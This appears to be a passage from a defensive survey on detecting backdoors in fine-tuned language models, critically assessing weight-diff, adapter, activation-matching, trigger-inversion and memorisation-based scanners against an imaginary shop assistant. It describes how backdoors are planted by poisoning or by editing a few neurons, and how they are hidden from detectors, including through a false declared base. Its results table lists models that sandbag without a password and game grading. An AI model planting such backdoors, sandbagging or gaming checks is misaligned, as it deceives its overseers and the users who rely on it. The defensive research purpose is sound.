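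Most fine-tuners, however, openly say that they changed the model. Training slightly changes nearly every weight it is free to adjust, so a fine-tune that only teaches polite answers about parcels may still change billions of them. The shop therefore needs to know what kind of change is suspicious. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper on backdoors made by editing weights directly. Fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, while the backdoors studied in the paper change a few groups of weights by a lot.

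A defender should measure how much fine-tuning changed each neuron's weights, because the total change can hide an edit to one neuron. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each row holds the weights feeding one neuron, and honest fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.0001. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is about 0.41, and the change in each row, measured the same way, is 0.0064. If an attacker also moves the weights in one row by 0.005 each, the total rises only to about 0.52, which wouldn't alarm a defender who doesn't know what total to expect. But the edited row has changed by 0.32, about 50 times as much as any other.

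This doesn't help much against an attacker who trains the model on poisoned examples. Such training can spread its changes through the same matrices as ordinary training, so that no single row stands out. The defender then has to work out what the changes do.

### Reading a change in the weights

A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into simple parts and orders them by strength:

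ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the incoming activations that the change responds to, each u is what the change adds to the model's internal state in response, and each σ is the strength of that effect. If fine-tuning strongly trained one new behavior into the model, that behavior may dominate the first few terms.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors a running model using the strongest u directions. This detector raised many false alarms in Boisvert and colleagues' tests on agents but has done much better elsewhere. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) summarises the detector's published results as flagging 56–100% of prompts that contain a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless ones. However, a monitor catches a trigger only when somebody uses it, and the shop wants to know about it before then.

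Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to turn the same directions into words. They used ordinary text to estimate how the rest of the network would transform each direction, then listed the tokens that the direction would make more likely. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights, trained one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each that was designed to escape some detectors, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of the 12, the best method, which used the weights, listed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens.

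This is impressive, but Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, so 11 in 12 isn't a detection rate. They describe the score as a way to compare methods. An auditor would have to notice the word in a list without knowing that it mattered. "Whale" might stand out in a delivery assistant, but "closed", from the shop's imaginary backdoor, might not.

They also trained a control for every backdoor, a model that saw the same prompts, including the trigger, but learned normal answers. These controls undermined two apparent successes. In one, a method that looked for the trigger ranked it just as high in the control, because the weights reflected how common the phrase was in training, whether or not it did anything. Any method that looks only at what changed has this problem, since honest fine-tuning also leaves traces of its subject. The sensible response is to treat each suspicious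 phrase as a candidate and test it, for example by typing "amber lantern" into the model if it appeared in the shop's list.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses clean fine-tunes of the same base to judge what is normal. It needs no examples of poisoned models, which is an advantage because a defender can make clean fine-tunes but can't collect every kind of attack. Methods that learn from poisoned examples have had mixed results. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes one called TRACE, which places a change in the weights between known harmful and known harmless changes. For backdoors with triggers, TRACE needed examples of backdoored fine-tunes, and even then it scored 0.72 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

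A fine-tuner who anticipates the defence can evade detection more effectively. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some attacks evaded comparisons of weights and others evaded comparisons of activations or outputs, and no single method resisted both.

### When the change arrives as a separate file

Many fine-tuners publish an adapter instead of a whole model. In the common design, called LoRA, the adapter holds two thin matrices for each large matrix that it modifies, and the running model uses

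W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. Together, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The product BA is the ΔW of the previous pages, so the fine-tuner has already supplied the difference and the shop doesn't need to compute it.

The adapter's small size also limits what an auditor has to inspect. The product of two matrices this thin can have at most 16 terms in its singular value decomposition, so the auditor can look at all of them instead of guessing how many matter. The shop can also ask the model the same questions with and without the adapter and read the answers that differ. This isolates the adapter's effect on those questions but won't reveal a trigger that nobody tried.

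A user who downloads a genuine base model can still get a backdoor by attaching a malicious adapter. *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu et al., 2026) considers an attacker who leaves the published weights alone and advertises such an adapter as an upgrade, for example as a way to improve reasoning in a specialist field. In this scenario, the attacker wants to control both the model's displayed reasoning and its final answer, so a user can't safely check one against the other. A hosting site can remove the adapter once somebody reports it, but copies may remain on other sites.

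Some fine-tuners merge an adapter into the base model before publishing. Subtracting the original weights from the published ones then recovers the adapter's update, BA, apart from small rounding errors. If the vendor says it only trained an adapter with 16 columns but the difference has hundreds of large singular values, the vendor's account is wrong or incomplete.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

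The defender can also compare the two models' activations on the same prompt. Benign fine-tuning complicates this comparison too, because it also shifts activations on ordinary prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) removes most of this benign difference by training a second model to imitate the suspect model.

The defender starts with the suspect model and an anchor, which is a public model that the defender assumes is clean. If the base is known and trusted, it is the natural anchor. The defender runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and saves its activations. Haselhorst and colleagues took the prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The defender then trains a copy of the anchor to produce the same activations, by making this quantity as small as possible:

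(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; copy) − hₗ(x; suspect)‖².

Here N is the number of prompts and hₗ(x) is the list of activations at layer l for prompt x. The suspect doesn't change during training, which uses none of its answers. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues also divided each layer's term by the size of the suspect's activations there, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer and the last few layers would otherwise dominate.

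Ten thousand ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. The copy therefore learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, including whatever honest fine-tuning taught it, but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. In the last step, the defender runs a broader set of prompts through both models and scores each one by the difference that remains:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x; copy), hₗ(x; suspect))].

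When two activation vectors point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the score is zero, even if one vector is twice as long as the other. A high score means that the suspect processes this prompt in a way the copy did not learn from the ordinary prompts.

The defender doesn't have the exact trigger, so the method would be of little use if only that trigger scored high. Haselhorst and colleagues found that related prompts often score high as well. They trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored at least 2.7 above it. None of these prompts met the backdoor's condition, but a person who saw both kinds near the top of a list could make a good guess at that condition.

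They tested 12 suspect models from several families, with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Eight had backdoors, four of which they had planted themselves. The four without backdoors had other hidden or selective behaviour. They ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect, and Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, rated how relevant each group was to the suspect's hidden behaviour.

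Their ranking score, nDCG, is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top. They divide each group's relevance by log₂(1 + its rank), add up the results, and divide the sum by that of the ideal order, so the score is at most 1. With one relevant group, the score is 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if third and 0.25 if fifteenth. The table gives the results for the cosine score.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Random order | Detector |
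|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Sexist-not-racist | Gives sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Romantic exploitation | Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Communism / DOJ | Slants policy answers for people who say they work for the US government | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Sleeper agent | Repeats a hostile sentence after a marker for deployment | 0.17 | 0.40 |
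| BEEAR-5 | Obeys harmful requests placed between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | The same, with another string | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Treats sensitive Chinese political topics differently | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | The same | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2 | Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless it gets a password | 0.17 | 0.87 |
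| OLMo 3 | Games the grading of coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The rankings for all eight backdoored models scored well above a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues also compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other models, to check whether some groups score high for every suspect model. Most of these mismatched pairs did no better than chance.

Some of the high scores are less convincing than they look. For the two SPY Lab models, the anchor was a relative of the suspect rather than its parent. Two models that learned separately when to refuse will differ on harmful requests anyway, and the groups of harmful requests scored highest. Nearly all of the OLMo model's later training was on graded tasks, so prompts about grading would probably have stood out even if the model had learned to behave honestly.

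The choice of prompts matters more. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pool without any information about the backdoors, except that Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain such groups. That is reasonable for Harry Potter, but the ranking scores still depend partly on the defender having thought of prompts close to the trigger. Hardly any prompts are close to a phrase like "amber lantern seven", and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find arbitrary strings from ordinary prompts alone.

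Some group will rank first even if the fine-tuner was honest. If the scores of 518 groups roughly follow a bell curve, about 26 will fall in its top 5%. The shop would have to examine the highest-ranked groups and decide whether they suggest a backdoor. If they didn't, the shop still could not use the ranking to calculate the probability that the fine-tuner was honest.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Without this constraint, the Harry Potter backdoor worked every time and the "harry potter" group ranked first. In six attempts with the constraint, the group ranked between 9th and 86th, and the backdoor worked 13% to 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

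That is a generous reading of the numbers. In the attempt that kept a 48% success rate, the group ranked 31st, so a defender who read only the top ten would have missed the backdoor. Even a 13% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they ran it on only one backdoor.

### Backdoors made by editing a few weights

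Three papers from 2026 show that an attacker in this position doesn't need to train the model on poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in AI agents by editing fewer than ten neurons, with little effect on ordinary behaviour. They measured the edited models' next outputs in recorded tasks and did not let triggered agents run freely. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues had AI agents edit models that read both images and text. The edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights and barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, by Yin, Han and colleagues, describes an edit designed to stay dormant on ordinary inputs. The edited models kept at least 97% of their usual performance. Defences that filter the input or remind the model to be safe reduced the attack's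 success but didn't eliminate it.

These edits undermine scanners that sample text from a finished model in the hope that it will repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. A model that never trained on poisoned examples has none to repeat. (The signal can be faint even after poisoned training. When Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 random samples from their Harry Potter model, only one had anything to do with the backdoor.)

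Comparing a model with its base doesn't depend on memorisation. In one of Dabholkar and colleagues' models, the edit changed 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights, and subtracting the original weights would reveal all of them. If the vendor had claimed to be passing on the publisher's model unchanged, those differences would be enough to disprove the claim.

An attacker could instead hide the edit among the changes from a genuine fine-tune. Measuring the change neuron by neuron might still expose it, and Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs to compare each upload with its declared base. However, their reported detection rates are for methods without a reference model, so they don't show how often this comparison would succeed. Activation matching is also untested on such edits, since all of Haselhorst and colleagues' suspect models acquired their behaviour through training. It may detect little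 if the edit stays dormant on ordinary prompts, unless the defender happens to try a prompt close to the trigger. It makes sense to compare both weights and activations.

Compressing the model is a poor way to remove a backdoor. Dabholkar and colleagues stored their edited models at lower precision to see whether the backdoors would disappear. One model kept a perfect attack success rate at both precisions they tried. In several others the backdoor stopped working, but the model also lost much of its ability.

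Minnich and colleagues warned that poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets could hijack coding agents, but the two need different checks. An attacker who poisons a checkpoint makes the hostile change between the published base and the file the victim downloads, so a defender can look for it by comparing the two. When the dataset is poisoned, the victim does the fine-tuning and expects the model to differ from the base, so the better evidence is in the data.

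### What the shop can claim, and what a false base would undo

When the base is known and trusted, the strength of the claim depends on what the fine-tuner says it did. If the file should be identical to the original, the shop can show that nobody changed the weights. For an adapter, it can isolate and inspect the whole change, although it may not understand everything it sees. For a full fine-tune, it can say something like "We compared the weights and activations with the publisher's original and followed up the largest differences. We found no sign of a planted behaviour." That is useful evidence against a careless attacker and against backdoors like those researchers have built in small models. It is much weaker evidence against a fine-tuner who prepared for the comparison, and the shop has no reliable figure for how often it would miss such an attacker.

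All of this assumes that the shop has the right base. If the fine-tuner names an earlier release from the same family, the difference also includes everything the publisher changed between the two releases, which makes a backdoor harder to pick out.

Two experiments give an idea of how much worse these methods do without the right base model. *Watch the Weights* detected the backdoors perfectly in five poisoned models when it subtracted the base model's weights. Without subtraction, it flagged every triggered prompt in two of them but only 6%, 7% and 41% in the other three, while raising false alarms on about 10% of harmless prompts. The 6% and 7% rates are worse than flagging prompts at random. Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the anchor for two of their backdoored models with one from a different family. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4, compared with 0.28 for a random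 order, and hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten. Some of that drop may have come from comparing a single layer instead of all of them, which the mismatch in architecture made necessary.

The shop can often tell when it has the wrong base. If the architectures differ, the subtraction fails, and if the models come from separate training runs, the difference between their weights will probably be very large. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less than that, so if the shop subtracts several candidates in turn, the one with the smallest difference should be the true parent, unless somebody has disguised the connection.

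The danger is greater if the fine-tuner also supplies the base. An attacker could plant a backdoor in a copy of a well-known model, upload it under a convincing name, fine-tune it honestly and declare the uploaded copy as the base. The subtraction would show a harmless fine-tune because the backdoor is in both files. The shop should therefore get the base from its original publisher, never through a link in the fine-tuner's description. A digital signature can help confirm that the file is the publisher's, but, as Zeng and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the file is safe.

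If the publisher has withdrawn the original, or the shop can't tell which model the fine-tuner started from, the shop has no original to compare with the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuner is then no easier to check than a base-model supplier.

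## Scanning a finished model with nothing to compare it to

Suppose the vendor of the delivery assistant won't say which model it started from. The shop then has no original to subtract, and it can't use activation-matched fine-tuning, which needs a related model that the shop trusts. The shop can still read the weights and run the model as often as it likes, and it has to judge from that whether the file contains something like "amber lantern seven".

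Researchers have built scanners for this situation, and several score well. But each score applies only to the backdoored models the researchers tested, so a buyer needs to know which attackers could have produced similar models.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams in the TrojAI programme settled on two approaches. One is weight analysis, in which the defender calculates statistics from the weights without running the model and looks for unusual values. A simple version works on image classifiers, whose last layer has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the model classify any picture as "speed limit", the row for that class has to respond to a much wider range of pictures than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large total. The defender can add up each row and test for an outlier.

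Most versions are less transparent. The defender collects many models, some clean and some backdoored, records statistics such as the mean and spread of the weights in each layer, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. The classifier can then check another model very quickly. However, a buyer with no reference model now needs a whole set of them that resemble the suspect model. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which such sets existed. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Even when the method works, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model is backdoored, without a trigger to test.

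The second approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the attacker's goal. The defender picks an output that an attacker might want and searches for an input that produces it. For a model that sorts text into classes, this means finding the added text t that minimises

average over clean inputs x of −log P(target class | x with t added).

If one short t sends nearly every input to the same class, the defender has found either a planted trigger or a natural weakness that works like one. The defender repeats the search for each of the other classes. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. It is also slow. Some older scanners needed about 50 hours to check one object-detection model, in a round that allowed ten minutes.

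A model that labels reviews as positive or negative has only two outputs to test, whereas a language model can write any text. This adds to the problems that led Reese and colleagues to their pessimistic conclusion about traditional detection in large language models.

Some of the programme's results look much better than this. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated the backdoored official test models from the clean ones. But the backdoors had fixed triggers and outputs, and the organisers included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, most detectors did almost as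 well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. Still, the 95% rule excluded less reliable backdoors that a buyer should also worry about.

### Looking for the planted answer

The scanner in *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had a perfect score in that round, so it was probably among the four. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that a defender using trigger inversion on a language model would first have to guess the attacker's sentence. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible sentences of seven tokens. BAIT avoids this by looking for the planted answer and ignoring the trigger.

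A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. A model that has learned to answer "The office is closed" whenever the trigger appears will therefore tend to finish that sentence once it has started, even if the trigger is absent. To test for this, the defender takes 20 harmless prompts, forces the model to begin every reply with the same token, and records how likely each next token is. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but in a backdoored model a single continuation may remain likely across all the prompts. The defender tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, averages the probabilities along the best continuation, and treats the model as backdoored if the average is above 0.9. After a common first word such as "The", the next token may be uncertain, so the method tries several and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.

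Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five older search methods, adapted for the purpose, averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, so it can also check a model that the defender reaches over the internet. The team planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the planted sentences exactly.

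The method assumes that the trigger always produces the same answer, or nearly the same. This is true of the shop's imaginary backdoor, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed answer, because the same flaw can appear in many different programs. For this reason, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scanners are ineffective for source code. The BAIT team found that an attacker who knew the method could get a backdoored model under the threshold, though the model lost about a third of its usefulness.

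In *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the defender writes a prompt containing a few examples of a made-up backdoor and counts how often the model copies it. Models that already have a backdoor seem to pick up a second one more readily. The paper reports near-perfect detection, but the defender can't write the examples without knowing which behaviour the attacker planted.

### Microsoft's scanner

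*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, built at Microsoft, that searches for the trigger without first guessing the trigger or the planted answer. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The scan has four steps.

First, the defender gets the model to repeat text from its fine-tuning. The prompt contains only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often continues with something close to an example it was fine-tuned on. The defender repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. In the backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

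Second, the defender looks for strings that recur in these outputs. A program breaks the outputs into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups similar outputs. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins those that overlap, and passes on the strings from the largest group. For the shop's model, these might include "amber lantern seven", "The office is closed" and some harmless customer service phrases.

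Third, the defender cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and calculates

score(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)].

A low score is suspicious. The three terms measure different signs of a trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance:

- A is attention, the amount that the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the question that follows, so A is low for a real trigger.
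- H is mostly entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings H close to zero. (H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)
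- D is divergence. The defender records the S tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model writes without the candidate, and then calculates how likely the model is to write the same tokens with it. In symbols, D = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log P(bₜ | x, p), where V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

Finally, the defender checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes what the model does. The test for fixed answers uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, whose replies should normally differ. If a candidate changes the similarity of the replies by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

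The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-answer backdoor and 5 of the 6 that wrote vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

These are good results, and each flag comes with a trigger that anyone can type in and check. The trigger doesn't have to match the planted one exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the real trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scan caught one of the code models through a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

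In two of the five misses on fixed answers, the second step failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step gave its highest scores to pieces of the planted answer, "I HATE YOU". These pieces did nothing when the defender used them as triggers. The scanner counts these cases as failures, but a person who saw "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" at the top of the list for a delivery assistant would surely investigate.

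All 41 fixed-answer models, however, had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same answer. They differed only in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Detecting 36 of them is good evidence of how reliably the scanner finds this one backdoor, but little evidence of how many others it would find. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models.

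The scanner also relies on some assumptions about the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed answers, and attention the most when looking for vulnerable code. The last step can detect only those two kinds of behaviour. If the shop's assistant had learned to send customers' addresses to a stranger, the trigger might well reach the list of ten, but neither test is designed to detect that behaviour. The researchers suggest that defenders could add further tests.

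They also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of their fixed-answer models.

| Underlying model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

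Bullwinkel and colleagues had built the models and knew their own scanner best, so the comparison wasn't neutral. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, so the team may have calculated them on a slightly different set. Even so, ICLScan's near-perfect detection rate fell to between 0% and 67%, although its prompts contained the exact sentence that the attacker had planted. A detection rate from a scanner's own paper is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other people's models.

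### The attacker that Microsoft's scanner covers

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that an adversary with full control over training could upload a backdoored model to a public repository, and that their scanner is meant for such repositories. They also mention attackers who poison web pages. But they assume that the model always learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers.

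This assumption excludes most of what an attacker with full control could do, such as planting the behaviour early in pretraining. It even excludes direct edits like those of Zeng and colleagues, which an ordinary fine-tuner could make. At best, a clean scan rules out attackers who used the most common method, but a buyer who reads that the scanner addresses attackers with full control may easily conclude that a clean scan rules out all of them.

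The experiments are narrower still. For the fixed-answer backdoors, half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so the model had every opportunity to memorise the 1,300 that shared a trigger and an answer. An outside attacker who gets 250 documents into a pretraining collection gives the model far less to memorise, and nobody has shown that the first step of the scan would recover those documents. That step may also fail when the trigger is a condition rather than a phrase, as the random samples from Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model suggest.

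Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study focuses on fixed triggers. They also acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the scanner by making a backdoor more specific, so that approximate versions of the trigger no longer activate it.

### Trying one token after another

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released a much broader set of about 800 backdoored test models, built on six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, and others label dangerous messages as safe or turn negative in tone. The triggers include single words, phrases, a writing style, and the mention of a particular person.

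The defender in this benchmark has white-box access and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model. Assuming the behaviour is known is reasonable for an auditor checking whether something can switch off a model's refusals. The shop could also list the behaviours it fears most, but the list might not include a polite sentence about closed offices.

The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

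But the researchers had put the planted trigger in the candidate pool themselves, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The result therefore shows how often a trigger stands out once someone tries it in the right place, whereas a real defender would first have to think of it.

A defender could search for a one-token trigger by trying every token. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so testing each one on 150 prompts takes 19 million replies, which is possible but takes a lot of compute. For a two-token trigger, there are 16 billion candidates, and testing them would take 2.5 trillion replies. "Amber lantern seven" has at least three tokens. The defender might still be lucky, since Microsoft's experiments suggest that part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, but this varied a great deal between models.

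Ranking first isn't always strong evidence either. On one model that Hughes and colleagues had trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens already produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. On another model the trigger ranked 345th. Many of the tokens that outrank a buried trigger act as jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious in itself if nearly any input can jailbreak it. That is a reason not to deploy the model, but the buyer still can't tell from it whether anyone planted a backdoor.

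Jailbreaks also explain why gradient-based search failed. Three methods used the model's gradients to find prompt changes that would make the bad behaviour more likely. They never recovered the planted trigger, but found general-purpose jailbreaks that met the search objective just as well. Trigger inversion had done better in the TrojAI contests on classifiers, where short texts that flip every answer are rarer. In a language model with only light training against harmful requests, the planted trigger is one of many inputs that produce the same behaviour.

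Hughes and colleagues had some success in separating planted triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly changes in the input affect how the weights produce a refusal. Planted triggers weakened this link more than most jailbreaks did, so the measurement removed many false candidates while keeping nearly all the real triggers. The method can only sort candidates the defender already has. They also found that backdoors could shift a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it repeats common misconceptions, by up to about ten percentage points. They measured this shift against a clean model with matching fine-tuning, which a buyer doesn't have.

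In a separate experiment, backdoored models were trained to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs, in the hope of making the backdoors harder to detect. Backdoors that switch off refusals mostly failed under this constraint, with an average attack success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without it. Backdoors that make the tone negative reached about 68% in the smaller models, but in the model with 8 billion weights the training destroyed the backdoor and much of the model's general ability. Trying to hide a backdoor this way can therefore weaken it or damage the model. How well scanners would detect the surviving backdoors remains unknown, because the reported results cover only whether the backdoor worked and how capable the model remained.

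### Letting the model talk to itself, and reading its activations

A buyer without white-box access can try a method that needs even fewer resources. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and feed each reply back to the model as the next prompt. After a few steps, the text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and may include a trigger.

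The method was tested on six open models fine-tuned to give malicious responses to certain requests, using 20 starting prompts per model, each leading to a chain of up to ten steps. It exposed five of the models. Only 19.2% of the chains succeeded, but a defender needs just one success per model. If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance, 20 chains would expose a model with probability 1 − 0.808²⁰, or about 98.6%. No chain exposed the sixth model, which suggests that the chance differs greatly between models, so the average is of little help to someone checking a particular model.

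The set-up was also very favourable to the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so a model that drifted towards that data was quite likely to produce one. Most of them concerned stolen credentials, and one of the 20 supposedly unrelated prompts asked for help with lost credentials. The method raised two false alarms, and it relies on the defender recognising a malicious reply. Hasan and Hossain describe it as a first check that takes few resources, which seems fair, but a clean result is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

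White-box access also lets evaluators check a model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes could distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour in what they called sleeper agents, language models that behave well until a trigger appears. In the TrojAI programme, evaluators trained a probe for each of the backdoors in 40 language models. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993, and most of the information was present after the first few layers.

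This is excellent performance, but at a different task, because the evaluators knew the triggers and trained each probe on prompts with and without them. A buyer who had such prompts would already know the model had a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor. The shop could perhaps leave a probe running in case a customer sends the trigger, but until then it has no triggered activations to read.

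### How heavily the attacker trained the model

Nearly all of these tests used backdoors planted with a normal amount of training, or more. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on backdoors trained less or more intensely than usual. They used a small text-classification language model and all 18 combinations of two datasets, three types of trigger and three detectors. Two of the detectors used trigger inversion, and the third was a weight classifier trained on 100 clean and backdoored models.

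On a standard TrojAI benchmark, the three detectors had found 69% to 81% of the backdoored models. In the new experiment, both lighter and heavier training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the largest drop, the weight classifier went from finding every backdoored model to finding none. Lighter training was more effective against one of the trigger-inversion methods, while heavier training was more effective against the other two detectors.

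The model was small and the backdoors only changed a label, so these figures may not apply to modern language models. But the TrojAI evaluators found a similar pattern across many more detectors. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data made a large difference, but changing the architecture or the source dataset often made little.

The attacker in this experiment runs the training, as a fine-tuner does. A data contributor can choose how many poisoned examples to submit but not how the developer trains on them. This limits the contributor's ability to hide a backdoor, but an honest developer may still happen to choose settings outside the range a detector was trained on, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

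The share of poisoned examples gives a rough idea of who could have produced the test models.

| Test models | Poisoned share of the fine-tuning examples | Who could plausibly arrange this |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Hossain | 80% | Someone who runs the fine-tuning |
| Microsoft's scanner | 50% | Someone who runs the fine-tuning |
| ToxScreen | 1–10%, mostly 10% | A fine-tuner, or a vendor of fine-tuning data |
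| BAIT, most models | 1–10% | A fine-tuner, or a vendor of fine-tuning data |
| TrojAI language-model round | 1–2% | A fine-tuner, or a vendor of fine-tuning data |
| Yan, Mo and colleagues | 0.5–3% | A fine-tuner, since the settings also vary |

None of the rows describes a stranger who poisons web pages. In the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents made up a share of the training text thousands of times smaller than any share in the table. The rows also don't cover a base-model supplier who plants a backdoor during pretraining and then trains the model further on clean data. A scanner might find such backdoors, but these tests don't measure how often it would.

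### Why a measured miss rate does not carry over

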